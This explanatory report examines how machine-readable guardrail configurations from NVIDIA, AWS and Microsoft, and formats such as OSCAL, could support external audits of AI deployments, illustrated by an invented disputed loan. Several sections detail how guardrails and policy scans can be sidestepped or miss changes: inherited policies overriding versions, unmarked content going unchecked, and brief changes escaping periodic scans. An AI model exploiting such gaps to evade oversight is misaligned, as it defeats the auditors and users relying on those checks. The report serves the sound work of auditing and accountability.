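# Machine-readable safety configurations as a basis for external audit of AI deployments

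## What an auditor of an AI deployment needs to establish

A safety configuration is a file, or a set of settings, that lists the protections around a deployed AI system: which filters apply to it, which tools it may use, at what thresholds and with what exceptions. Companies increasingly write these configurations in a form that software can read and enforce, much as they already do with cloud server settings. Because the files carry version numbers and dates, they might support a kind of audit that AI has mostly lacked, in which an outsider could check which protections a system had on a particular day. The file would give a more exact answer than a policy document or an interview with an engineer, but whether that answer was correct would depend on much besides the file.

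### What a deployment consists of

The model is only one part of what people use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes OpenAI's GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that joins several models to a chat interface, web access and content processing. Other parts of a deployment matter as much to an auditor. The system prompt gives the model standing instructions ahead of the user's input. Filters check text on its way in or out. Tool permissions determine what the system may do beyond writing text, such as querying a database or sending a payment, and monitoring records what happens and raises alarms. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (2026) treats these as separate stages, and the attacks on them differ. For example, odd character encodings can get text past an input filter, while an AI agent (a system that takes actions with little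 supervision) can chain permitted tool calls into something nobody authorised.

The parts of a deployment often belong to different companies. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, describe a customer service chatbot for which one organisation supplies the model, another hosts it, and a client developer adds guardrails and company knowledge. Each party can generally see and control only what it manages. An outside auditor sees a content-moderation service as a single component, while an insider sees a model with filters, review queues and customisation layers. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) likewise finds that no single actor has a complete picture of the supply chain. A configuration from one company therefore covers only that company's share of the protections, and the company may not know about changes elsewhere, such as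 its cloud supplier retraining a filter.

### Guardrails, configurations and versions

A guardrail is software around an AI model that checks, blocks or changes its inputs, outputs or actions. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, defines a slightly narrower term, "runtime guardrail", as a mechanism that allows, denies, delays, escalates or reshapes an action while the system is running. This definition usefully excludes governance documents and after-the-fact audits. A filter that stops medical advice therefore counts as a guardrail, unlike a staff handbook that forbids it. A log alone is not a guardrail either, because recording what a system did neither enforces a policy nor stops anything, as Naik, Saroj and colleagues (2026) point out in *TRACCIA*.

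Safety configurations tend to be declarative: they state a required condition and leave software to bring it about or check it. For example, the rule "Block any reply that the violence classifier scores above 0.8" does not specify how the classifier scores the reply. The large cloud companies sell guardrail products that customers control through settings of this sort. An auditor can understand such a rule without reading the program that applies it, but cannot tell from the rule alone whether the program applies it correctly.

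A version is one saved state of the configuration, with a number and, if the company keeps proper records, a history of who changed what and when. To check that two copies of a version are the same, engineers compare hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if any part of the file changes. When Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, altered a line of a guardrail's code, the resulting hash failed to match the expected one in all ten trials. A match shows only that the auditor's file is the same as some other file, so its value depends on what the auditor knows about that other file. An auditor can detect a change made in June by using a hash that an outsider received in March, but not by using one that the company computed in September from a file it says dates from March.

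### Who does the checking

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation's records, technology and claims by someone qualified, so that others can rely on the claims or on the organisation's compliance with a standard. It uses "verification" for the smaller task of confirming that one specific claim is true. An auditor would mostly use a safety configuration for verification in this sense. How much others should believe the result depends on who did the verification and who set its terms.

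In an internal review, the company's own people check the system. The formal version is internal audit, a function that reports directly to the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes it as designed to have unrestricted access to internal information, although some firms outsource part or all of the work. This access is an advantage, but according to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), outside stakeholders and the general public do not regard internal audits as credible and independent.

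A company can instead commission an audit from an outside firm, but the company then has a large say in what the auditors examine. Brundage and colleagues observe that when AI developers give outside assessors access to non-public information, they usually do so under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that the developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

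In an independent audit, the auditor, not the company, sets the criteria and reports the findings, even unfavorable ones. Brundage and colleagues would protect this independence with mandatory disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and industry. The audited company may still pay for the audit, which they treat as a problem that requires other funding models. In practice, then, commissioned and independent audits differ by degree, and the common label "third-party audit" can cover both. Independent auditors also tend to have less access. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) describes the trade-off between an outsider who may lack critical data and an insider who may have a conflict of interest.

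A regulator has legal power to inspect, so the company cannot simply refuse the inspection or narrow its scope by contract. But the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* notes that many regulators have never had to inspect an algorithm before, and finds gaps in both their legal remit and their skills. The EU's AI Act adds record-keeping duties for some uses of AI, which would at least give an inspector records to request.

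None of these labels guarantees its own accuracy. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023) warns that without common standards, a claim that an AI system has been audited is hard to verify, whoever did the audit, and could do more harm than good. Coverage is also incomplete, because Brundage and colleagues direct their proposal at the developers of the most capable models and leave aside firms that only deploy what others have built. They add that an audit of such a firm would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the underlying model or system.

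### An invented example: the disputed loan

A hypothetical lender uses an AI system to assess loan applications. It buys access to a language model from a developer and runs the system on the servers of a cloud company, which also supplies filters. The lender writes the system prompt, gives the system one tool (a credit bureau look-up) and chooses which filters apply. It records these choices in a safety configuration with numbered versions.

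Version 12 of the lender's configuration contains no rule about health. On 3 March the lender replaces it with version 13, which adds a filter that must remove health information from an application before the model reads it. On 5 March the system recommends refusing an applicant who had attributed a gap in earnings to cancer treatment, and the lender refuses the loan. The applicant suspects that the illness counted against them and disputes the decision. The lender responds by producing version 13 and pointing to the rule.

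The file is genuine and the rule is in it. That settles one of the four things an auditor needs to know.

### Declared, in force, executed, effective

A protection is declared if someone recorded that it applies to the deployment. It is in force if it was the active setting on the running system at the time. It is executed if it ran on the request in question, and effective if it prevented the harm.

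Computer security routinely draws similar distinctions. In the assessment step of the *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016) from NIST, the US standards institute, assessors determine whether controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". Koch wants evidence of what controls exist, whether they executed and what effect they had. Neither list has a separate item for whether the approved setting was the live one, although NIST's "implemented correctly" could cover it. Experience with AI products has already given auditors a reason to check this separately.

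In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball and video games. xAI said an employee had bypassed its code review and made an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions (Newsday, 2025). Until the repair, Grok ran on instructions that differed from the reviewed ones, a difference engineers call configuration drift. People noticed because the effect was so crude. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist who tested Grok, thought that whoever made the change had made a mistake that caused the answer to appear far more often than intended. A subtler edit might have lasted much longer. xAI responded by publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so the public can read the instructions xAI declares. It also promised checks to stop employees from altering the prompt without review.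 These checks address the fault more directly, but outsiders have to take xAI's word for them. Comparing the desired state with the actual state, which is how NIST describes automated assessment, would address the question of which instructions were in force.

A safety rule can be switched on and still fail, as happened with Microsoft's Copilot Chat, an assistant that can search a worker's email. Customers could set a policy that kept Copilot away from anything labelled confidential. According to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), a fault in Microsoft's code let Copilot pick up labelled messages from the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite the policy. Other folders appeared to be unaffected. Customers first reported the problem on 21 January 2026, and Microsoft was still rolling out the repair on 10 February. An auditor who read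 the settings then would have found the policy switched on, and a test on an inbox message would probably have shown it working. To discover the failure, the auditor would have needed a record of how Copilot handled a labelled message in one of the two affected folders.

A guardrail can also run and still miss unsafe content. Jin and colleagues built their system to prove that a guardrail had executed, using attestation (a statement about the loaded code, signed with a hardware-protected key), and they insist that nobody should advertise this as a proof of safety. By their own figures, the content filter they used, Llama Guard 3, caught 54% of the unsafe material in a public set of chat examples, and 41% of what it flagged was safe. Better filters will make fewer errors, but *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that perfect enforcement cannot be guaranteed in general, while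 acknowledging that software can enforce some particular policies exactly.

A good outcome also does not show that the protections worked. If the lender's model would have given no weight to the applicant's cancer treatment anyway, the decision would have been the same with the filter switched off.

### What the auditor must find out about 5 March

For the disputed loan, the four claims turn into four questions that call for different records.

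| Claim | Question | Evidence that would answer it | How the claim could be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared | Did version 13 require the health filter for this kind of application? | The file, its change history and its approval, with a hash that someone outside the lender already held | The lender's website promises the filter, but no version of the file contains it |
| In force | Was version 13 active on the server that handled this application? | A reading of that server's live settings on 5 March, matched by hash to version 13 | The file requires the filter, but one server missed the update and still runs version 12 |
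| Executed | Did the filter process this application before the model read it? | A record of this one request, with the filter's result and the configuration version | Version 13 is active, but applications from a broker's website take a route around the filter |
| Effective | Did the filter keep the cancer treatment from influencing the decision? | The text before and after filtering, the rest of what the model received, and tests of the filter on similar applications | The filter runs, but recognises names of diseases and overlooks "chemo" |

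The auditor also needs to establish what the date refers to. "Replaced on 3 March" might mean that a committee approved version 13 that day, that an engineer saved it, or that the last server loaded it. The date settles what was running on 5 March only in the third case.

The auditor will also arrive late. If the complaint reaches an auditor in September, when the lender is on version 19, inspecting the live system will reveal almost nothing about March. Brundage and colleagues note that any audit's conclusion can be accurate on the day and misleading within days or weeks, and they recommend continuous automated monitoring for things that change quickly, such as configuration drift. Without such monitoring in March, the auditor depends on whatever records the companies made at the time. The lender holds the configuration history, the cloud company probably holds the filter's logs, and the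 developer knows which model answered. The auditor has to match these records for a single application and, because all three companies have an interest in the result, needs some reason to believe that nobody edited them after the applicant complained.

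## What a machine-readable safety configuration contains

The lender and its numbered versions are invented, but several companies publish formats that a real lender could use for such a configuration. The formats differ in ways that affect how much an auditor can learn, such as whether a saved version can change later and which settings take precedence when two configurations cover the same request. The easiest format to read is a plain text file that a company keeps alongside its own code.

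### The lender's two versions, written out

NeMo Guardrails is open-source software from the chip company NVIDIA. It sits between an application and its language model, and takes its settings from a file named `config.yml`. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration* groups the checks, which NVIDIA calls rails, by what they act on: the user's input, retrieved documents, the course of the conversation, the use of tools and the model's output. In NVIDIA's style, with extra lines for the version number, the system prompt and the permitted tool, version 12 of the lender's configuration might look like this:

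```yaml
version: 12
system_prompt: loan_prompt.txt
tools: [credit_bureau_lookup]
models:
  - type: main
    model: developer/credit-model-4
  - type: content_safety
    model: cloudhost/content-safety
rails:
  input:
    flows:
      - content safety check input $model=content_safety
  output:
    flows:
      - self check output
```

The `models` lines name the language model that assesses applications and a separate model that screens text for harmful content. Under `rails`, the lender lists the checks it wants. The screening model examines each application on its way in, and a language model reviews each answer on its way out. Nothing in the file concerns health. Version 13 replaces one line and adds five:

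```diff
- version: 12
+ version: 13
  ...
        - content safety check input $model=content_safety
+       - mask sensitive data on input
  ...
+   config:
+     sensitive_data_detection:
+       input:
+         entities: [HEALTH_CONDITION]
```

Standard software can produce this comparison for any two versions, so an auditor can see how they differ. The new line under `flows` switches the masking on, and the lines under `config` specify what to mask. If an engineer had added only the `config` lines, the file would have listed health data as something to mask, but the software would still have passed it to the model.

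The file does not define what counts as a health condition. NVIDIA's examples cover names, email addresses, phone numbers and card numbers, so the lender would probably have to supply its own detector for illnesses, and that detector would determine whether "chemo" gets through. The system prompt is also in a separate file, `loan_prompt.txt`, so someone can change the model's instructions without changing the hash of the configuration. NVIDIA also keeps the prompts for some checks in a second file next to `config.yml`, so an auditor should ask for a hash of the whole folder.

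The way the software runs the checks also affects the results. An option called `parallel` starts the input checks together to save time, but NVIDIA warns that checks that alter the text, as the lender's masking does, can then give wrong results depending on which one finishes first. NVIDIA also offers a faster engine, which an operator can turn on through a setting outside the file. If the configuration includes a check that this engine does not support, the software reverts to the standard engine and issues a warning. Two servers with identical files could therefore run the checks differently. They would also leave different records, because the faster engine does not yet support the same telemetry.

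Geada (2026), in *Developing LLM guardrail configs locally with NeMo Guardrails*, reports that the software company Red Hat is helping NVIDIA develop and support this format. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* describes a gateway that applies one set of rails to the tool calls of AI agents. The NeMo Guardrails code is public, so an auditor who doubts what an option does can read it. The large cloud companies' guardrails are closed products, so auditors have to rely on their documentation.

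### Amazon Bedrock: versions and inherited policies

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to models from many developers through its Bedrock service, and lets customers apply a guardrail to them. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists six kinds of filter. Content filters detect hate, insults, sexual material, violence, misconduct and attempts to manipulate the model, each at a strength the customer chooses. Denied topics are subjects the customer describes, such as investment advice, and word filters match exact words or phrases. Sensitive information filters block or mask personal data, including patterns the customer defines. Grounding checks compare a reply with its source documents and the user's question, and automated reasoning checks test the reply against logical rules.

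Bedrock checks the input first. If a filter blocks it, the user gets a prepared message instead of a reply. Otherwise Bedrock checks the model's reply, then delivers it, masks parts of it or replaces it, as AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* explains. The filters don't check the reasoning that some models write out before they answer.

A customer edits a guardrail as a working draft and then saves a numbered snapshot. AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026) describes the numbered version as immutable. If a record from March lists version 13, the lender can still show an auditor the March settings in September, provided it has kept that version. If the record lists the draft instead, the auditor can use it to look up only the draft's current settings.

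A saved guardrail version has no effect until requests pass through it. *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (AWS, 3 April 2026) reports the full release of a feature that lets a company's head office enforce a guardrail across all its AWS accounts. Head office writes a policy file in JSON, a text format for structured data, that names the guardrail and its version. The version cannot be a draft, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock policy syntax and examples*. Head office then attaches the file to the whole organisation, one unit or a single account, and any accounts beneath inherit it.

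If the organisation, the account and the application each specify a guardrail, Bedrock applies all three and enforces the strictest setting, so an application cannot weaken the company's guardrail by adding its own. The policy files that name the guardrails combine differently. According to AWS's *Understanding management policy inheritance*, AWS merges them into one "effective policy" for each account, and by default a lower-level file can overwrite, extend or remove what it inherits. In AWS's example, the organisation permits the cost-centre labels "Development" and "Support", and a unit's file replaces both with "Sandbox". Bedrock policies use the same merging rules, so a file attached to the lending unit could replace version 13 with version 12, or add the lender's model to a list of exclusions, unless head office had locked those values.

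An auditor who reads only the head-office file could miss this. AWS has a command that displays an account's merged policy, but an auditor of the March decision would need a copy of the result from March. Reconstructing it later requires all the policy files from that date and the order in which they were attached. AWS uses that order to resolve conflicts between files at the same level, so an administrator can change the outcome by detaching a file and reattaching it, without editing the file.

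The policy can also leave gaps that are easy to overlook:

- Bedrock enforces guardrails separately in each region, AWS's term for a geographic group of data centres. If the lender sets a policy for one region only, its calls to Bedrock in another region fall outside it.
- The policy can exclude models, and a model on both the included and the excluded list counts as excluded. AWS's sample file excludes two embedding models, which turn text into numbers for search.
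- The policy can let the application mark which content to check. Under this "selective" setting, Bedrock checks a whole user message if it carries no marks, but only the marked part once there are any. An unmarked system prompt goes entirely unchecked. If the lender's software marked only the field for the purpose of the loan, a letter about cancer treatment would get past the filter.
- Automated reasoning checks do not work under central enforcement. AWS warns that including them makes requests fail.

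AWS is less clear about what happens if the policy names a guardrail incorrectly. AWS's *Best practices for using Amazon Bedrock policies* warns that a malformed identifier makes every Bedrock call in the affected organisation fail, but *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management* also lists "non-enforcement of safeguards" among the consequences. The difference matters to an auditor because staff would notice a total outage but might not notice calls that went through without a guardrail.

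### Microsoft Foundry: minimum settings and delayed reports

In Foundry, Microsoft's service for building and running AI systems, a guardrail is a named collection of controls. Each control specifies a risk, the points at which to look for it and the action to take. Controls can check user input and model output and, for agents, tool calls and tool responses. The action is either "annotate", which labels the content and lets it through, or "annotate and block". A filter shown as active could therefore be one that only labels content and never blocks it.

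The customer attaches the guardrail to a model deployment by entering the guardrail's name in the `raiPolicyName` field. The deployment holds only that name, and the thresholds are in a separate object. Microsoft's configuration guide has customers edit that object in place and describes no equivalent of AWS's fixed, numbered versions. A deployment record from March with the right guardrail name would therefore not by itself show what the thresholds were in March.

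Foundry also handles overlapping guardrails in nearly the opposite way to Bedrock. An agent's guardrail replaces that of the model it uses. In Microsoft's example, the model's guardrail checks for violence at one level and the agent's at another, with no check on tool calls, and Foundry applies only the agent's settings. A developer can also name a different custom guardrail in the header of a single request, which overrides the deployment's guardrail for that request. To learn which guardrail applied to the disputed loan, the auditor would need the request as well as the deployment's settings.

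Labels in a configuration can mislead an auditor. The "Low" threshold flags content of low severity and above, so it catches the most, but Microsoft's overview calls it "Least restrictive". This looks like a mistake, and an auditor who trusted the label would rank the settings backwards. A configuration can also include controls that do not run where a customer might expect them to. For example, Foundry does not run a guardrail's groundedness check when the customer assigns that guardrail to an agent.

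A company can impose minimum requirements across many deployments with Azure Policy, Microsoft's general tool for checking cloud resources against rules written as code. If a deployment breaks a rule set to "Audit", Azure Policy reports the breach. If the rule is set to "Deny", it rejects the change. Microsoft's four built-in rules for content filtering, all still in preview, offer only Audit or Disabled. The built-in rule that restricts deployments to approved models also offers Deny. Microsoft also publishes a custom rule that rejects any deployment whose model name and version are not on an approved list. With the built-in rules, the lender could prevent an engineer from deploying an unapproved model, but could only get a report if an engineer weakened the filters.

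The report is also delayed. Microsoft says a new guardrail policy can take up to 30 minutes to appear in Foundry, and results appear only after Azure Policy finishes its scan. For the approved-models rule, Microsoft tells customers to allow at least 15 minutes for the rule to take effect and typically up to 24 hours for breaches to appear on the compliance page. If someone weakened a filter and restored it between two evaluations, that page could show unbroken compliance. A scan of deployment settings would also probably miss a single request that used a different guardrail.

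Companies can exempt deployments from the minimum, and Microsoft suggests doing so for test environments and for older systems that cannot meet new requirements. An auditor needs the list of exemptions along with the policy, because an exempt deployment can fall short of the minimum without breaching the policy.

### Proposals for a common format

An auditor who examined lenders on all three systems would have to learn three formats and three sets of rules for combining them. Several authors have proposed a common format that would spare auditors this work.

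*Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) describes a JSON file with ten sections that accompanies an AI agent. Its core is a list of rules, each specifying an actor, an action, the action's target, a condition, and whether to allow the action, deny it or escalate it to a person. Exceptions need a named approver, a justification and an expiry period. Other sections specify which logs to keep and for how long, set numerical targets, and link the file to clauses of the EU AI Act and other frameworks. Before deployment, the company stores the file's version number and hash in a registry.

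One example card governs a bank's payment agent. The agent may pay up to 2,000 to a known payee if the risk score is below 0.70 and several checks are clean. It must escalate a first payment of 1,000 or more to a new payee, and it must refuse if the customer has not passed identity checks. The paper prints only a selection of the rules, and none of them covers a first payment of 500 to a new payee. The full card may cover this case. If it doesn't, the validator that comes with the format would not detect the gap, because it checks for faults such as missing sections, dates in the wrong order and mismatched log fields.

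The same card specifies that payment logs are kept for 90 days. If the lender had copied that figure, it could have deleted the records of 5 March in early June, before the auditor arrived in September. But everyone could at least have known this in advance, whereas the lender's fifteen lines don't state how long logs are kept.

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes something closer to an operating licence. An assessment scores a deployment from 0 to 100 on risk (R), alignment with intended goals (A), effects on third parties (E), human control (C) and auditability (T). The standard rule approves the deployment if min(R, A, E, C, T) ≥ τ, where τ stands for the thresholds set for that country and use, so a high score on one measure cannot make up for a low score on another. The operator receives a signed certificate with the permitted scope, any conditions, an expiry date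 and a hash of the supporting evidence. The certificate can lapse or be revoked after an incident.

As printed, the formula would make it easier for a more dangerous system to pass, because Saparning defines R as the probability and severity of harm and E as the size of the impact on third parties. Presumably higher scores are meant to indicate safer systems, but a standard that computers apply has to define this. The paper also credits hashes with exposing fake audits, but a report that was false from the start still has a valid hash.

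No regulator, standards body or major cloud company appears to have adopted either proposal. Mavračić lists institutional adoption as future work, and the example cards are the paper's own. Saparning sets out a timetable in which insurers would require certificates in 2026–2027 and regulators would follow in 2027–2029, but reports no pilot. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems while they run, groups Policy Cards with Agent Skills, Anthropic's format for giving a model instructions for particular tasks. This does not show that Anthropic uses the cards.

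In June 2026, *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) argued that the policy languages of existing products, including one of Microsoft's toolkits, cannot express everything regulators need, and recommended a language with explicit duties and exemptions from them. In August, *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026) presented a versioned format that a lawyer should be able to write without learning a complex policy language. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) followed in September with another language, meant to work on any platform. Three further proposals in four months suggest that the field is far from agreeing on a common format, and for now an auditor will mostly encounter the vendors' own.

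### Protections the file does not record

A common format would still describe only some of the protections around a deployment. For instance, developers train models to refuse certain requests, but the lender's file contains only the model's name. If the developer retrained the model and kept the name, its refusals could change without any change to the configuration. Recording the exact release, as in Microsoft's rule for approved model versions, would help, but it would not show how the model behaves.

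Suppliers also run checks that the customer did not write. *Beyond Training* notes that Anthropic's computer-use feature, which lets a model operate a computer, comes with confirmation steps and classifiers against prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the model reads). Microsoft assigns a default guardrail to models, and customers need its approval to turn off the filters for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm on the models it sells directly. A filter may therefore have run even if the lender's file does not list it.

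Configurations usually don't record human review either, so an auditor can't tell from them whether a loan officer read each refusal carefully before it went out or approved a hundred in ten minutes. Policy Cards can record that review is required. The card for a medical triage assistant, for example, requires clinicians to review cases and sets a target of 15 minutes for the median time until they do. An auditor would need other records to check whether a clinician read a particular case.

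The hardest omission to detect is when a configuration doesn't record a change in the classifier behind a setting. AWS periodically updates the models that power its guardrail filters, and the updates apply automatically. An immutable version therefore fixes the categories and their strengths, but not the software that decides whether a sentence belongs in a category. By September, the lender's version 13 could treat the same application differently than it did in March, even though its hash was the same. If the auditor resubmitted the disputed application and the filter removed the reference to cancer, this would be weak evidence that it had done so on 5 March.

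AWS recommends that customers keep testing their guardrails. If the lender had run the same set of sample applications every week and kept the dated results, the auditor could at least see roughly when the filter's behaviour changed. A company that hosts its own screening model can also keep a copy of the model and record its hash with the configuration. The lender cannot do this because its screening model runs on the cloud company's servers, and the line `cloudhost/content-safety` does not even include a release number.

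## How cloud compliance checks settings with code, and how well it has worked

Auditors of ordinary cloud services faced the lender's problem before anyone sold AI guardrails. A company would declare in a document that it encrypted its data or restricted access to its servers, and an auditor would look at screenshots. Engineers then began to write such requirements as policy-as-code, rules that software can automatically check against a system's actual settings. This works well on simple settings, but the US government has found it much harder to get companies to hand over the results in a form that outsiders can check.

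### One rule, from setting to record

Suppose the lender stores loan applications in the cloud, in containers that cloud companies call buckets, and requires every bucket to use encryption. Software can check this only if it gets the settings as structured data. The cloud company supplies them through an API, an interface that lets one program request information from another. In simplified form, the reply might be:

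```json
{
  "buckets": [
    {"name": "loan-applications", "encrypted": true},
    {"name": "broker-uploads", "encrypted": false},
    {"name": "old-archive"}
  ]
}
```

The lender's engineers write the requirement for a policy engine, a program that compares data with rules and returns a decision. Open Policy Agent, a widely used open-source engine, has its own language for this, called Rego:

```rego
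package storage

deny contains message if {
  some bucket in input.buckets
  not bucket.encrypted
  message := sprintf("%s has no encryption", [bucket.name])
}
```

The engine produces a message for each bucket whose `encrypted` field is false or missing, so it flags `broker-uploads` and `old-archive`. If the engineer had written `bucket.encrypted == false` instead, the engine would have flagged only `broker-uploads`, because `old-archive` has no value to compare with false. Both versions look reasonable on a quick reading, so an auditor should test the rule on settings that ought to fail.

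Open Policy Agent only returns the decision. Another program, such as the lender's deployment tool, has to act on it, and an engineer could set that tool to print a warning and carry on. An auditor who sees a correct rule and a correct decision still needs to check whether the tool enforced the decision.

The engine can also log each decision, with the time, the data it received, the result and the revision of the rules it used. The log is the most useful part for an auditor, because anyone with the same rules and data can rerun the check and should get the same result. But the operator has to switch logging on, and can have the engine remove sensitive fields, possibly including ones the auditor needs.

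A pass shows only that the settings meet the rule. Amazon has encrypted new files in its S3 storage by default since January 2023, so a rule that checks only whether encryption is on will nearly always pass. It would pass even if the lender had opened a bucket to the public by mistake. With Amazon's default keys, S3 decrypts a file for anyone who has permission to read it, which in a public bucket is everyone.

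### Blocking, scanning and drift

A company can check proposed changes before they go live and block any that fail, or scan the live settings on a schedule and report what it finds. Azure Policy's Deny and Audit options roughly correspond to these two approaches. Many companies use both because each catches problems the other misses.

Blocking stops a wrong setting from taking effect, but only if the change passes through the checkpoint. If the checkpoint is in the lender's deployment tool, an engineer who fixes an outage through the cloud company's control panel bypasses it. A checkpoint inside the cloud company's API is harder to avoid. Neither checkpoint helps much with buckets created before the rule, unless someone later tries to change them.

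Scanning can find a wrong setting however it came about, but periodic scans, such as Azure Policy's evaluations, can miss one that is corrected before the next scan. If someone turns off encryption for one hour at a random time, a single daily scan has about a 4% chance (1 in 24) of detecting it. An auditor can reconstruct the settings between scans if the cloud company logs every change and the customer has kept the log.

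Scans exist mainly to catch drift. FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that certifies cloud services for government, defines drift as changes that cause deviations from the "intended and assessed state", including changes to privileges, software and running processes as well as configurations. The word "assessed" makes this definition broader than the usual engineering one. The lender intended to replace version 12 with version 13, but an assessor who had examined only version 12 could arguably call the replacement drift. Some tools reverse drift automatically by restoring the approved settings. This is good for security, but it erases the evidence unless the tool first records what it found.

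Companies also need exceptions. For example, a rule against public buckets can't apply to the bucket that holds images for the lender's website. Engineers often keep a list of exceptions with the rule, giving an owner and an expiry date for each. As with Azure Policy's exemptions, an auditor also needs this list as it stood on the day in question.

Exceptions also tend to last. Under FedRAMP's older procedure, a cloud company with a known weakness filed a plan with dates for repairing it. According to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, companies mostly used these plans to accept weaknesses for long periods. FedRAMP has now replaced the plans with a required list of accepted weaknesses.

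### OSCAL: from one check to a whole assessment

A policy engine's log can show that three buckets had certain settings on a certain morning, but a government buyer wants to know which of a long list of security requirements a service meets, how it meets them and who checked. The Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL), a NIST format, expresses this information as structured data in several linked types of file, which NIST calls models. The bucket rule could appear in all the main models.

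| OSCAL model | What it contains | The bucket rule in it |
|---|---|---|
| Catalog | A full list of security requirements, called controls | Control SC-28, protection of stored information |
| Profile | The controls chosen for one level of risk, with any values filled in | SC-28 applies to services of this class |
| Component definition | How a product can meet particular controls | The storage service offers encryption |
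| System security plan | How one system meets each control | The lender turns encryption on for every bucket |
| Assessment plan | What the assessor will examine, and how | Read the settings of all buckets through the API |
| Assessment results | What the assessor observed, and when | On 5 March, two of three buckets had no encryption |
| Plan of action and milestones | Known weaknesses and dates for repairing them | Encrypt `broker-uploads` by 1 April |

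The files refer to one another by identifier, so software can trace a failed check back to the requirement behind it. The system security plan contains what the company declares, and the assessment results contain evidence about what was in force. But OSCAL does not require software to generate any of this content. An employee can type a paragraph about encryption into a system security plan, and the file will still be valid.

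### A standard format that nobody submitted

FedRAMP exists so that federal agencies can share one assessment of a cloud service instead of each doing its own, though each agency still decides whether to accept the risk. FedRAMP (2025) says it was in crisis in late 2024. Final approvals took more than a year, automation promised for years had not been delivered, and only a little more than 350 services had completed the process in 13 years.

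In the traditional route, known as Rev5 after the fifth revision of NIST's catalogue of controls, one person writes out how the service meets each control and another reads it. NIST and FedRAMP began work on OSCAL in 2016 to replace much of this writing. FedRAMP reported in RFC-0024, a proposal published in January 2026, that it had processed more than 100 Rev5 authorisations in 2025 without receiving any submissions in OSCAL.

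RFC-0024 attributes this to a chicken-and-egg problem: agencies have no machine-readable files to use until companies produce them, and companies have little reason to produce files that agencies don't use. That is probably part of the explanation, but a FedRAMP pilot suggests that OSCAL itself was also an obstacle. FedRAMP had been testing a new, more automated route called 20x, and it reports that 26 cloud companies joined the first pilot with the aim of automating their checks. The pilot required machine-readable material, but none of its formal participants used OSCAL to structure it, even though they had volunteered to automate.

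RFC-0024 describes a 1990 review in which NIST could not tell whether federal agencies' security plans were real planning tools or "only artifacts produced to satisfy an external submission requirement". A better format would not have solved this problem, because a company can write JSON just to meet a requirement as easily as it can write a Word document.

FedRAMP's answer to this is "deterministic telemetry". RFC-0024 defines it as verifiable data that comes directly from an authoritative source and represents "a factual and reproducible observation of the attributes of a system", such as its state, configuration or behaviour. Output from generative AI does not qualify. The cloud company's reply about the lender's buckets would qualify, but a paragraph about the lender's commitment to encryption would not, even in a JSON file.

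However, the proposal required only that cloud companies submit their packages in a machine-readable format. It said they "should" use deterministic telemetry "where feasible". FedRAMP planned to list companies that did so higher in its public marketplace, and to label other companies' diagrams as "artisanal artifacts" that might be unreliable.

### What FedRAMP finally required

Most public comments on RFC-0024 expressed deep concern about the complexity of the change, and nearly all asked for more time. In March, FedRAMP conceded both points. FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome from RFC-0024 Rev5 Machine-Readable Packages* (2026, notice NTC-0009) limited the full requirement to services in Class D, the new name for the highest of the old security levels. Classes B and C, formerly Low and Moderate, would supply mostly structured text. RFC-0024 would also have made companies update their packages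 by the end of the month after a significant change, but under the notice Class D companies would update them twice a year. A package could therefore be nearly six months out of date, which matters for any audit of past events.

The final Consolidated Rules of June 2026 changed the requirements again. FedRAMP's *Security Decision Record* (2026) describes the document that replaces the system security plan, and requires it in both human-readable and JSON form for Classes B, C and D. More companies therefore have to supply JSON than the March notice suggested. But the JSON needs much less structure than a full OSCAL package, and OSCAL is now only an option in some cases.

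| | RFC-0024 (January) | NTC-0009 (March) | Consolidated Rules (June) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rev5 services that must supply a full record in machine-readable form | All | Class D | Classes B, C and D |
| Format | OSCAL, or another public format that at least five certified companies maintain | To follow in the final rules | JSON that fits FedRAMP's own templates; OSCAL optional in some cases |
| New applications | From 30 September 2026 | From 1 May 2027 | From 1 January 2027 |
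| Services that already have a certificate | Next annual assessment after 30 September 2026 | Next annual assessment after 1 November 2027 | From 1 August 2027, with grace until the next assessment |

These requirements are best checked in the rules themselves. GovDataHosting's *FedRAMP Changed Its Vocabulary — and Its Operating Model*, a vendor's guide to the new rules, says Rev5 companies must use OSCAL by 30 September 2027 or lose their certificates. That date comes from the January proposal, which would have accepted formats other than OSCAL. FedRAMP's own pages also need careful reading. The grace period for the Security Decision Record lasts until a company's first assessment after 1 August 2027, which for some companies could be in the summer of 2028, but FedRAMP's *Important Deadlines* says all grace periods end on 1 February 2028.

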